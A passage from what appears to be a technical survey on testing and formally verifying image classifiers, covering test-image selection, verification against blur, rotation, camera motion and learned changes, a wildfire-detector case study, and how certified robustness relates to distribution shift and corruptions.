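Code coverage is useful for finding code that no test has run, even when the correlation is weak. An inactive neuron is much less informative, so the comparison with ordinary software does little to justify neuron coverage. Neither kind of coverage can identify a feature the developers forgot. Foretellix's *DeepXplore and new ideas for verifying ML systems* (2017) gives the example of a driving network never trained to drive on the left, which could have full coverage and still be full of errors. Pei and colleagues replied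 that they completely agreed.

### Choosing which images to test or label

Suppose a company has 100,000 unlabelled photographs and can afford to label 1,000. If it wants to find mistakes, the best-supported method is to start with the images about which the network is least certain. One such score, DeepGini, uses the probabilities p that the network assigns to the classes:

uncertainty = 1 − (sum of p² over all classes)

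With two classes, the score is 0 for a completely certain network and 0.5 for an even split. In the two-neuron network with k = 1.9, turning the two class scores into probabilities with a softmax gives these results:

| Input | Margin | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 1.9 | 0.23 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.9 | 0.41 |
| (1, 0) | −0.1 | 0.50 |

Uncertainty puts the misclassified input (1, 0) first, whereas a suite that covers every activation pattern can miss it.

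Guo and colleagues list two studies that compared coverage with uncertainty for this purpose. Wei Ma and others (2021) found that uncertainty was much better than coverage or surprise at picking out misclassified images. Weiss and Tonella (2022) confirmed that DeepGini outperforms neuron and surprise coverage, and found that choosing the images with the lowest top probability works equally well. These scores need only one run of the network per image and no record of its neuron activations.

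Choosing test images by the network's uncertainty misses the mistakes it makes confidently, and the most uncertain images may all be much alike. Choosing varied images can help with both problems. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* measured variety using image features, without looking inside the network under test, and found that variety indicated faults more reliably than coverage did.

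Mutation testing is another way to judge a whole test suite. The tester makes damaged versions of the network, for instance by training on some wrong labels, and counts how many can be distinguished from the original using the suite. In a 2020 comparison by Jahangirova and others, summarised by Guo and colleagues, mutation scores were more sensitive than neuron coverage or surprise to the number of errors a suite revealed. However, making and running many networks takes a lot of computation.

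These methods select unusual or difficult images, so they are unsuitable for estimating how often the network fails. That estimate requires a random sample. If the network misclassifies 20 of 400 randomly chosen photographs, its error rate on the whole collection is about 5%, with a standard error of about 1 percentage point. The company could use 400 of its 1,000 labels for this estimate and the other 600 to look for mistakes.

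## Verifying against rotation, blur, lighting and other real changes

Brightening a photograph by a tenth of the full scale leaves it easy to recognise but changes every pixel by 25.5/255. For colour photographs, researchers usually verify ℓ∞ balls with a radius between 1/255 and 8/255. Even at 8/255, the best certified accuracy described earlier for CIFAR-10 is about 40%. A ball large enough to contain the brightened photograph also contains a huge number of images that no change in lighting could produce, and a proof for the ball would have to cover them all.

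Brightening depends on a single number, the amount b added to every pixel. Every brightened copy of an image x0 has the form x0 + b·(1, 1, ..., 1), so the copies over a chosen range of b form a line segment in the space of images. To verify only these copies, a tester can add a layer before the classifier. This layer takes b as input and outputs the brightened image, and an ordinary verifier then checks the combined network for every b in the range. The layer's constants include the original image, so each test image needs its own combined network.

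In the two-neuron network, brightening sets both pixels to b, with b between −1 and 1. The inputs of the two ReLUs are then 2b and 0. For k = 2.5, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound on the margin of 2.5 − 2 − 0 = 0.5, which is the exact minimum. When the two pixels could vary independently, the same method gave a lower bound of −1.5.

Having few parameters also makes it practical to split the input range, which is infeasible when hundreds of pixels vary independently. A verifier can cut the range of b into 100 pieces and bound the margin on each. Verifying a deep network with a single input can still be hard in the worst case, but having one parameter helps a great deal in practice.

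### Brightness and contrast

Contrast multiplies every pixel by a factor a and brightness adds b, so together they turn a pixel value v into a·v + b. Because v is constant, this is linear in a and b, and one linear layer can express it exactly. In real images, pixel values are also capped at 1. A ReLU can express this cap too, since for brightness alone min(1, v + b) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − v − b).

*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) turned this approach into a general tool called Semantify-NN, which adds layers for many kinds of semantic perturbation and passes the result to any existing ℓp verifier. Its certified ranges were two to three orders of magnitude larger than those the same verifier gave when each change was converted into an equivalent ℓp ball. Nearly all of that gain comes from checking only the images that the change can produce,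 instead of every image in the ball.

### Blur

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The grid of weights is called a kernel, and applying it across the image is a convolution. For example, a camera that shakes along a diagonal gives a 3 × 3 kernel with 1/3 in each entry on that diagonal and 0 elsewhere.

An early method, from *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017), tries every possible blur kernel size. Sizes are whole numbers no larger than the image, so an MNIST image has only 27 blurred versions, with kernels from 2 × 2 to 28 × 28. Running the classifier on all 27 proves whether any of them changes the prediction, but only for full-strength blur at each size.

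To cover a continuous range of strengths, Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, let the kernel change gradually from one that leaves the image alone to one that blurs it. With strength z between 0 and 1, the diagonal kernel has 1 − 2z/3 in the centre and z/3 in the other two diagonal entries. Because the original image is fixed, the result is

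x0 + z·(blurred x0 − x0)

which is again linear in one parameter. The same construction works for sharpening and for box blur, which averages all the pixels in a square.

An earlier method by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed gave each pixel an interval from the darkest to the lightest value in its neighbourhood. If three pixels in a row have the values 0, 0 and 1, horizontal blur can raise the middle one to 1/3 at most, but its interval runs from 0 to 1. The method also lets every pixel vary independently. With 3 × 3 kernels, it verified at most 30% of images for small MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, and none for some of these classifiers. It proved nothing on the networks that Brückner and Lomuscio used, while their method certified most properties when the kernel was small and the blur weak.

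*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (Duong, Le and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriS, a tool that uses the same linear formula for blur. The researchers tested it on three image networks from the verification competition, the largest being a CIFAR-100 ResNet with 2.5 million parameters. They used motion blur at three angles and allowed 30 seconds per problem. The table gives the results with the verifier NeuralSAT.

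| Blur strength z | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 523 | 17 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 374 | 145 | 21 |
| 0 to 1 | 202 | 294 | 44 |

At full strength, most of the failures are real and only 8% of the problems remain unsettled, so the verifier is no longer the main obstacle for this kind of change. As expected with a single parameter, splitting the input solved more of the blur problems than splitting neurons. α,β-CROWN solved 77% to 81% of them by splitting the range of z and 65% to 70% by splitting neurons.

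The paper also reports that VeriS "successfully verifies 78%" of its 5,508 problems, some of which involve sound recordings or heart signals. That figure counts counterexamples as successes, and proofs alone make up 64%.

For comparison, the researchers replaced the blur layer with a separate interval for each pixel. The verifier returned a counterexample for every one of the 1,620 image problems, even at the weakest setting. The counterexamples lay within the intervals but were not blurred copies of the original. The intervals were not necessarily the tightest possible, so tighter ones might do less badly.

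The linear formula is limited because it models partial blur as a mixture of the sharp image and the fully blurred one. For a horizontal blur over five pixels, z = 0.5 gives the weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. A camera that moved about half as far would instead spread the light evenly over three pixels, and no value of z produces that. The formula also covers only the blur angles the tester chose, so proofs for 0° and 45° do not cover 30°.

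*Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (Duong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriDou, which lets each entry of a blur kernel vary separately. To cover all blur angles from 0° to 45° with a 5 × 5 kernel, it marks the 11 entries that a rotating line would cross and lets each take any value from 0 to 1/5. It can also add independent noise of up to 0.04 to each pixel. Across five networks, combining blur and noise produced counterexamples for 65% to 99% of the problems, compared with at most 20% for noise alone.

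A larger perturbation set can only have more counterexamples, so some of this increase was inevitable. The set also includes changes that are not blur, because the 11 entries need not add up to 1. If each is 1/5, for example, the image becomes more than twice as bright. Duong, Nguyen and colleagues counted only counterexamples that scored as similar to the original on an automatic measure. This removes the most extreme cases, but the remaining images may still include some that camera shake could not produce.

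### Rotation, scaling and shear

To compute one pixel of a rotated image, a program rotates the pixel's position backwards to a point in the original image. That point usually falls between pixels, so the program uses bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels. Scaling and shear (a sideways slant) work the same way, with different formulas for the position.

As the rotation angle grows, the point in the original image that a pixel samples moves along an arc, and the pixel's value changes with the brightness along that arc. For a pixel at the edge of an MNIST image, 14 pixels from the centre, a 5° rotation moves the point by about 1.2 pixels, which can be enough to cross from the black background to a white stroke. An ℓ∞ ball around the original image would then need a radius of 1 to contain the rotated image, and a ball that large contains every possible image.

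ReLUs can express the interpolation exactly, because the weight of a pixel at distance d along one axis is max(0, 1 − |d|), and |d| equals ReLU(d) + ReLU(−d). VeriS uses this encoding to stretch and compress sound recordings and heart signals in time. It proved 947 of 1,944 such properties, but the combined networks had 22 to 48 million neurons, compared with 27,000 to 41,000 for a simple filter. Rotation adds sines and cosines, which ReLUs cannot express exactly.

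The usual approach is to bound each pixel by simple functions of the angle. DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives each pixel one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound:

w·θ + c ≤ (pixel value at angle θ) ≤ w′·θ + c′

All the pixels share the same θ, so the bounds preserve much of how they change together. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, build on DeepG's way of finding these lines. For a lower bound, it works as follows:

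1. Choose a sample of angles and compute the pixel's value at each.
2. Solve a linear program for the line that stays below all the sampled values with the smallest average gap.
3. Find a limit on how far the line could rise above the true curve between the samples. This uses a Lipschitz constant for the gap between line and curve, and branch and bound on the range of angles.
4. Lower the line by that amount.

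Suppose a thin dark line passes across a pixel as the rotation angle θ goes from 0 to 1 degree, so that the pixel's value is |θ − 0.5|. If the method samples only the two ends, it gets 0.5 both times and proposes the constant 0.5 as a lower bound. This bound is wrong because the true value at the midpoint is 0. But the value changes by at most 1 per degree, and no point is more than half a degree from a sample, so the error cannot exceed 0.5. Lowering the bound by 0.5 gives 0, which is sound.

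Batten and colleagues improve on this by using several lines on each side. In the example, the lines 0.5 − θ and θ − 0.5 together match the true curve from below, and the verifier requires the pixel value to be above both. If the pixel became lighter and then darker, extra lower lines would not help as much, because the largest of several linear functions can follow a valley but not a peak. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the method settled up to 32% more cases than earlier methods.

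### Camera motion

As a car approaches a stop sign, its camera's angle to the sign changes, and one side of the sign may look larger than the other. Rotation, scaling and shear cannot produce this perspective effect. For a flat surface, though, an exact formula called a homography maps each point in one view to a point in another. It depends on how the camera moved and where the surface is, and it divides by depth, which makes distant parts look smaller.

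Turning the camera sideways (yaw) is the simplest case. If f is the camera's focal length in pixels, turning by an angle θ moves the source of the central pixel by f·tan θ. With f = 100, a turn of 5° moves it by about 8.7 pixels. This holds even if the scene is not flat, because the camera stays in one place.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) combines these formulas with the bounding method of Batten and colleagues. The Lipschitz argument fails where the depth is zero, because dividing by the depth makes the pixel's position jump there. For yaw, this happened only at angles of at least 72°, far outside the ranges tested. The table shows how many of 100 images the verifier VENUS certified for two of the competition's benchmarks.

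| Camera change | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Roll, up to 5° | 61% | 69% |
| Pitch, up to 5° | 5% | 10% |
| Yaw, up to 5° | 25% | 7% |
| Movement along x, up to 1 m | 50% | 21% |
| Movement along y, up to 1 m | 73% | 83% |
| Movement along z, up to 1 m | 53% | 24% |

The two highest rows, roll and movement along y, involve no perspective. Under the chosen camera geometry, roll rotates the image and movement along y shears it. For the traffic-sign networks, the verifier certified no image for any of the six changes. The degrees and metres depend on an assumed camera, since an MNIST digit has no real distance from a lens. The researchers chose the focal length to give reasonable changes of view.

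An image can go uncertified even when the network classifies it correctly at every camera position in the range. VENUS is complete for the pixel bounds it receives, but those bounds also allow images that no camera position would produce. On MNIST, the share of images certified under yaw fell from 76% at 1° to 25% at 5° and 0% at 10°, probably in part because the bounds became looser. Splitting the range into smaller intervals would tighten the bounds but take more time. On CIFAR-10, computing the pixel bounds already took 31 minutes on average, compared with 41 seconds for verifying the network.

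Durand and colleagues also tested a classifier that detects, for a pilot, whether the runway is visible. They certified 16% of test images for camera movements of up to 10 centimetres, and 1% for rotations of up to 1°. The network had not been trained for robustness, so better figures may be possible.

Scenes with depth are harder, because nearby objects shift more than distant ones and may hide them. According to Durand and colleagues, Hanjiang Hu and others certify camera motion in such scenes using a form of smoothing, but need a point cloud, a set of measured 3D positions, for each scene. The MetaRoom benchmark for camera motion uses radii such as 0.00001 metres, a hundredth of a millimetre, and a camera on any vehicle vibrates by far more than that. The movement in the runway experiment was 10,000 times larger, at 10 centimetres, but moving a camera that far barely alters the view of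 a runway hundreds of metres away.

### Changes learned from examples

There is no short formula for fog or snow, so *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori et al., 2022) trains a generative model on pairs of unchanged and changed images. The model takes an image x and a few latent variables z, and produces a changed version of x. The perturbation set contains every image the model produces for x while z stays within a distance δ of zero. The verifier checks the generative model and the classifier as one network, with z as its input.

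Generative models usually end with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps each pixel between 0 and 1. An MNIST generator has 784 sigmoids and a CIFAR-10 generator has 3,072. Enclosing each sigmoid between two straight lines loses precision, and splitting every sigmoid into fine pieces in advance takes too long. Wu and colleagues begin with two lines per sigmoid and look for a counterexample. If the counterexample relies on an incorrect sigmoid value, they add a bound made of two straight pieces that excludes it, then search again. In one experiment with sheared MNIST images, this raised the average certified δ from 0.139 to 0.157, compared with 0.104 for linear bounds without search.

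The table shows how many of 100 images they verified for ordinarily trained classifiers.

| Learned change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST, scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

As with explicit formulas, changes that move parts of the image are harder to verify than changes in lighting. Comparisons between rows are rough, though, because δ measures distance in the latent variables and each generator has its own scale. A δ of 0.1 could be a large shear in one generator and a slight change in brightness in another. The scale also varies between images, because the model adjusts it for each one. A user therefore cannot read from δ how many degrees of rotation a certificate covers.

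The training method also affects certified robustness. In one MNIST experiment, training on images altered by the learned change raised certified robustness at δ = 0.1 from 62.4% to 86.6%, while adversarial training raised it to 73.8%.

### Detecting wildfires from the air

Most of these experiments use benchmark networks, but *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) verifies part of a wildfire detector that Elbit Systems developed for aircraft with infrared cameras. One network picks out suspicious spots. A second receives two 25 × 25 crops of the same spot, an earlier one without a fire and the current one, and gives a confidence score. The system raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold. The researchers used α,β-CROWN to verify the second network, which has about 92,000 parameters.

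The first property is that a stronger fire signal must not lower the score. To test it, the researchers added a fire pattern, multiplied by a factor s between 1 and 2, to a real background. The score at every s had to be at least the score at s = 1. A single linear layer with s as its only input can generate these images.

All 2,011 queries finished within about five minutes. The property held for 1,134 of them (56%) and failed for 877 (44%). The score can fall slightly and stay above the threshold, so a failure does not always mean a missed fire. A proof does not guarantee that the system detects the fire either, because the score at s = 1 might be too low to begin with. The property also permits some falls in the score. For example, it holds if the score rises from 0.7 to 0.95 and then drops to 0.8 as the fire gets stronger.

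The second property is closer to what the users need. A distant fire is smaller than a pixel, and the camera's optics spread its light over a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. Manufacturing tolerances make the spread differ slightly between cameras. The property has four parameters, and the score must stay above the threshold for every position of the fire within its pixel, every spread in the permitted range, and every intensity between two limits.

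The manufacturer supplied a function that computes the patch, but it contains operations that verifiers do not support. Refaeli and colleagues trained a small network of about 18,500 parameters to imitate it, and put that in front of the detector. With a limit of four hours on a GPU for each query, the results were:

| Result | Queries |
|---|---|
| Proved | 548 |
| Counterexample found | 212 |
| Out of time | 1,251 |

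These also add up to 2,011, although the paper's description of the experiment gives 1,698 blur queries. According to the results table, the verifier proved the property for 27% of backgrounds and left 62% undecided. A proof took more than two hours on average, while a counterexample took 44 seconds. Four parameters and a small extra network made a modest detector very hard to verify, which suggests that combining blur, rotation and lighting in one proof would be difficult.

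Even so, the counterexamples have been useful. The developers analyse them to find which backgrounds cause errors, then add similar images to the training data.

### Errors in the model of the change

All these proofs cover only the images the added layer can produce. If the layer's formula is wrong, or a generative model renders fog inaccurately, a proof may hold for those images but not for real ones.

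The two-neuron network with k = 1.9 shows how accurate the formula for a real change must be. Suppose a formula models a change in lighting as turning the image (0, 0) into (t, 0), with t at most 0.9. The margin is at least 1.9 − 1.8 = 0.1, so the property holds. If the real change can reach (0.96, 0), the margin falls to −0.02 and the label is wrong. Since the margin changes by at most twice the largest pixel change, the proof is guaranteed to hold for the real change only if the formula's error is less than 0.05 in every pixel.

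Some errors, such as rounding, are easy to bound. A digital image has 256 levels per colour, so when a rotated image is saved, rounding changes each pixel value by at most half a step, or about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Lipschitz step in the methods for rotation and camera motion accounts for the error from replacing a curve with straight lines. It makes the bounds sound for the formula, but does not show whether the formula omits something.

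Durand and colleagues assume that the surface is flat, that the lens distortion is known and that nothing blocks the view. These assumptions are reasonable for a stop sign on an empty road, but a branch in front of the sign violates the third. Turning the camera also brings areas outside the original photograph into view. They filled these areas with black or by repeating or reflecting the edge, none of which matches what a real camera would capture. On CIFAR-10, with yaw of up to 2.5°, they certified 34% of images with black filling and 42% with either alternative.

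veriFIRE has two blur models to check, the manufacturer's function and the neural network that approximates it. The manufacturer compared its function with laboratory measurements and found the error negligible relative to the sensor's noise. Refaeli and colleagues then compared their network with that function on training examples and on separate examples, and the errors were below the noise floor. This is good evidence, but a larger error might occur at a combination of position, spread and intensity that nobody sampled, and even a small error might move a score from just above the threshold to below it. The researchers plan to verify the blur network itself.

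The theory behind learned changes is weaker. Wu and colleagues cite a theorem that if the generative model is trained well enough, then with high probability a real changed image lies within a small distance β of an image that the model produces from a z of length at most α. A certificate is therefore relevant to the real changed image only if δ is at least α. Even then, it covers the model's image, which may differ from the real one by up to β.

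A tester can close such gaps by also letting every pixel vary by the largest possible error, which surrounds each modelled image with a small ball. VeriDou's combination of blur and pixel noise already has this form. This extra variation would add only 25 inputs for the wildfire detector, one for each pixel in the patch, but a whole photograph would again need the thousands of independent inputs that the method was designed to avoid. The tester also needs a proven limit on the error, which nobody has for a generative model of fog.

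Wu and colleagues suggest that when a proof fails, a person can inspect the counterexample to tell whether the classifier is at fault or the generative model has produced an unrealistic image. A successful proof provides no image to inspect, so a person cannot tell from the result whether the generative model leaves out some real form of fog.

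## What a verified neighbourhood says about images met in use

Suppose a developer verifies a traffic-sign classifier around 1,000 test photographs and concludes that it will be reliable on the road. The conclusion follows only if four things are true:

1. The test photographs are a fair sample of those the classifier will meet.
2. The perturbation set contains the changes that photographs undergo in use.
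3. Every image in the perturbation set has the same correct label.
4. The verified network behaves like the program that runs.

Rounding and software bugs can break the last assumption, although the risk from rounding seems minor for a normally trained network in single precision. The other three assumptions are about the images, and a verifier does not check them.

### New images from the same source

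Proofs for the balls around 10,000 test images directly cover almost none of the images a classifier will meet in use. Two handwritten 3s nearly always differ in at least one pixel by almost the full range from black (0) to white (1), so neither is in a ball of radius 0.3 around the other.

Certified accuracy on a test set estimates the share of new images that the network would classify correctly and the verifier could certify. This holds if the test images are a random sample from the same source as the new images and nobody used them for training or tuning. If the verifier certifies 6,510 of 10,000 test images, the 95% confidence interval is about 64.2% to 66.0%. The estimate does not identify which new images, a third or so, would have no certificate. A user could run the verifier on each new image, but without the correct label this can only prove that the prediction is stable.

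The estimate is too high if the developer trains several networks and keeps the one with the best certified score. Le and Cao object that this amounts to tuning the random seed on the test images. The objection is right in principle. The weak correlation between the two halves of their Mars images is limited evidence that the chosen network loses its lead on new images, because each half had only 50 images. The developer needs new images to measure the chosen network.

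### Images from a different source

A confidence interval does not account for distribution shift. Suppose certified accuracy is 65% on photographs taken in clear weather, but a fifth of the photographs in use show fog. Without results on foggy photographs, the developer knows only that overall certified accuracy will be between 52% and 72%, and a larger sample of clear photographs would not narrow that range.

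In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how much robustness networks keep under such shifts. They attacked 706 networks, most of them trained to resist attacks, on images from 23 kinds of shifted data. Average accuracy under attack fell by 18% for CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ changes, 31% for those trained against ℓ2 changes and 24% for ImageNet networks. Networks that were more robust on the original data also tended to be more robust on the shifted data. A comparison between two networks may therefore hold under new conditions better than either network's score does.

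The results above come from attacks, but certificates also become weaker on corrupted images. CIFAR-10-C contains the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, each at five levels of severity. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) certified several smoothed classifiers on it. For a basic one trained with Gaussian noise, the average certified radius fell from 0.392 at the mildest level to 0.298 at the most severe, and accuracy fell from 68.6% to 59.6%. The loss also depends on the kind of corruption. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) reports a drastic decline for smoothed classifiers on low-frequency corruptions, which vary slowly across the image, as fog does.

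A certificate for a foggy image is as valid as one for a clear image, but certified accuracy on clear images does not predict how many foggy images will get a certificate.

### Corruptions outside the ball

Thick fog or a large change in contrast changes many pixel values by much more than 8/255. The changed image is outside the ball, so the certificate for the original doesn't apply. Training a classifier to be robust within the ball might still help with such changes, and researchers have tested this on CIFAR-10-C and on ImageNet-C, which applies similar corruptions to ImageNet photographs.

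The early results were mixed, and fog and contrast were the main trouble. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compared an ordinary ImageNet network with one trained on noisy images:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Trained on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast, mildest level | 68.2% | 66.5% |
| Contrast, most severe level | 9.7% | 2.8% |
| Fog, mildest level | 67.3% | 65.1% |
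| Fog, most severe level | 51.0% | 39.6% |

When the researchers compressed the corrupted images, the noise-trained network did slightly better than the ordinary one at the mildest levels but still did worse at the most severe. The way a benchmark stores its files can therefore affect the comparison.

*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that adversarial training against ℓ∞ changes can greatly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, again mostly on fog and contrast. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) reported better results from training against ℓ2 changes on CIFAR-10-C. Average accuracy rose in all four groups of corruptions (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), but accuracy on fog and contrast fell, which the group averages don't show.

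Low contrast may be so difficult for these networks because training for a ball of radius 8/255 teaches them not to rely on faint edges, which may be all that a low-contrast image has. Suppose the edge of an object is 0.1 brighter than its background, and a loss of contrast reduces the difference to 0.03. Changes of 0.015 on each side could erase that edge, and the ball allows changes about twice as large.

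### Newer results, including certified training

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) extended the comparison to certified training. On corrupted versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, both certified and adversarial training helped with local changes such as blur, noise and pixelation, but did badly on global changes in brightness and contrast. The two methods also had different strengths. On MNIST, for example, certified training was better than adversarial training when the corruption reduced the digit to its edges, but worse when it added a stripe. Models with higher certified accuracy did not reliably do better on corrupted images.

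Their score is the accuracy on corrupted images divided by the accuracy on unaltered ones. This favours networks with low accuracy on unaltered images, which can score higher than other networks while making more mistakes on corrupted ones. On CIFAR-10, one of their certified networks for ε = 8/255 classifies 54.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 91.3% for ordinary training. If the certified network kept 90% of its accuracy under some corruption, it would classify 48.9% of the corrupted images correctly. The ordinary network would need to keep only 54% of its accuracy to match that.

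Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, report the accuracies themselves. They trained networks on five collections of small medical images and tested them on versions corrupted by, for example, noise, blur, contrast changes and compression. Adversarial training used changes of up to 4/255. The table shows accuracy, averaged over the classes, for the two collections with the clearest effect.

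| Images | Training | Unaltered | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples (PathMNIST) | Ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue samples (PathMNIST) | Adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans (OctMNIST) | Ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans (OctMNIST) | Adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Adversarial training gave the best results on corrupted images for every collection except chest X-rays for pneumonia. From these figures, however, the adversarially trained network makes fewer mistakes overall than the ordinarily trained one only if more than about 37% of the tissue images, or 24% of the retinal scans, are corrupted this badly. A clinic with well-maintained equipment might do better with ordinary training if it has no reason to fear attacks.

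Mouton and colleagues also investigated why adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. They changed each training image slightly so that an ordinary network gave it a randomly chosen wrong label, then trained a new network on the changed images with those labels. The images would look mislabelled to a person, yet the new network scored 59.2% on the original tissue images, where guessing would give 11%. The ordinary network had evidently learned faint patterns that predict the correct class but that a tiny change can reverse. Adversarial training discourages the use of these patterns, which makes a network less vulnerable to such changes but also deprives it of some useful information.

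Nearly all adversarially trained networks show this loss of accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 of them with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. On unaltered images, the adversarially trained networks were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet for ℓ∞ training, and 3.5 on CIFAR-10 for ℓ2 training. On CIFAR-100, the average loss was 17.5 points, or 14.0 for the ten networks with an exact architectural match. Some of the difference may come from other details of training, which the comparison does not hold fixed. Users whose images rarely undergo small adversarial changes still get the lower accuracy on ordinary images.

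If the developer knows which changes to expect, it is better to train for them directly. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) used learned models of snow and rain to alter pictures of traffic signs during training. The resulting networks consistently outperformed both ordinary and adversarially trained ones on signs in snow and rain. Searching for the worst weather the model could produce gave the strongest results, but choosing the weather at random worked nearly as well and took less computation.

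### Shifts in real photographs

All of these corruptions are artificial. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) examined shifts in real data, such as photographs collected in a different way. Methods that helped against artificial changes gave little or no consistent improvement on these shifts, and even training on 1,000 times more data fell far short of closing the gap. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) concluded that adversarial training can reduce robustness to distribution shift, though it helps under particular conditions.

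Larger models have made more progress. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models on corruptions, artistic renderings, overlaid patterns and other visible changes. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a failure rate about 13 percentage points lower, compared with about 3 points for a tenfold increase in training data. The best model, the largest version of DINOv2, failed on an average of 10.3% of images. It has about a billion parameters, many times more than any network in the verification competition.

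Zimmerli and colleagues also trained three smaller networks on photographs covered by semi-transparent geometric patterns. The networks learned to cope with patterns in new shapes but not in new colours. Evidently, robustness to one visible change does not always transfer, even to a similar one.

For most corruptions that move an image outside the ball, a certificate is at best indirect evidence of how well the classifier will perform. It is somewhat encouraging for blur and noise, but for fog and contrast it may even be associated with worse performance. A developer who cares about those changes has to test the classifier on them or verify it with a perturbation set designed to cover them.

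### When the correct label changes inside the ball

A property that requires one label throughout the perturbation set is wrong if a person would label some of those images differently. This happens at ε = 0.5, where every ball contains the same grey square, but it can also happen at smaller radii. Suppose a faint stroke of brightness 0.25 closes the top of a handwritten 9. With ε = 0.3, the ball contains a copy without the stroke, which a person would read as a 4. If a verifier proves that the network returns "9" for every image in the ball, it has also proved that the network misclassifies the copy without the stroke.

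Euclidean balls have the same problem. Erasing a stroke of ten pixels with brightness 0.5 moves the image a distance of 0.5 × √10, or about 1.6, and smoothing can certify larger radii. Perturbation sets based on physical changes also need care, because a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9.

Zimmerli and colleagues cite work in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, however large the network and its training set, partly because some attacked images also fool people.

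*False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025) estimated how often a verifier's counterexamples are not real mistakes. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on six networks from the verification competition, with ε = 0.03 or 0.05 for MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10. Asking an expert to label thousands of counterexamples would have been impractical, so they used an ensemble of other networks, nine for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10. A label counted as acceptable if about 30% of the ensemble gave it, so an image could have more than one acceptable label. A counterexample counted as false if the tested network had given it an acceptable label.

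Afzal and colleagues report that 6.9% of the counterexamples for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10 were false. Those figures match only the first network in each group. The counts across all the networks give 5.7% for MNIST and 3.4% for CIFAR-10.

They also inspected the counterexamples for those two networks by hand:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples inspected | 695 | 615 |
| False according to the ensemble | 48 | 12 |
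| False according to a person | 79 | 35 |
| False ones that the ensemble missed | 44 | 27 |

By these counts, 11.4% of the MNIST counterexamples and 5.7% of the CIFAR-10 ones were false. The paper's text gives 12.86% for MNIST, which does not match its own counts. The ensemble missed more than half of the false counterexamples on both datasets, so it is a poor substitute for an expert, though it may be useful for a first selection.

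Afzal and colleagues then relaxed the property to let the network give any label that the ensemble accepted for the original image. This raised the number of proofs over the six MNIST tests from 1,572 to 1,682, or 7%, so ambiguous labels explain only a small part of the failures at these radii. The problem is probably worse at ε = 0.3, the larger of the two usual radii for MNIST, but this experiment did not test radii that large. The relaxed property is also weaker, because a network that reads a picture of a 1 as a 7 passes if the ensemble accepts both labels.

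### What a proof adds to sampling

Verification can still exclude failures too rare for random testing to find, which is its main advantage. If 3,000 randomly altered copies of an image all pass, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of such copies fail. But 0.1% of a ball with more than 26^784 images is still an enormous number of images, and an attacker does not choose at random. In the experiments by Mouton and colleagues, ordinary networks that did well on unaltered images had an accuracy of at most 0.04% under attack. If a proof shows that the ball contains no counterexample, no attack can find one there.

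The argument is strongest when the perturbation set matches the threat. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard photograph in which turning one pixel green made a network read a red traffic light as green. The set of all one-pixel changes contains every attack of this kind, and no such change alters what a person sees. Because certification takes so much computation, Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend it for safety-critical or security-critical systems and suggest approximate diagnostic methods for others.

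### The distribution of robustness over images

Certified accuracy at one radius doesn't show the radius at which each image fails. Two networks may both be robust on 60% of images at ε = 0.02, while the remaining images fail just below that radius for one network and at a tenth of it for the other. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues therefore estimate a critical ε for each image, the largest radius at which a complete verifier can still prove robustness. They repeatedly narrow a range of radii, running several verification queries in parallel.

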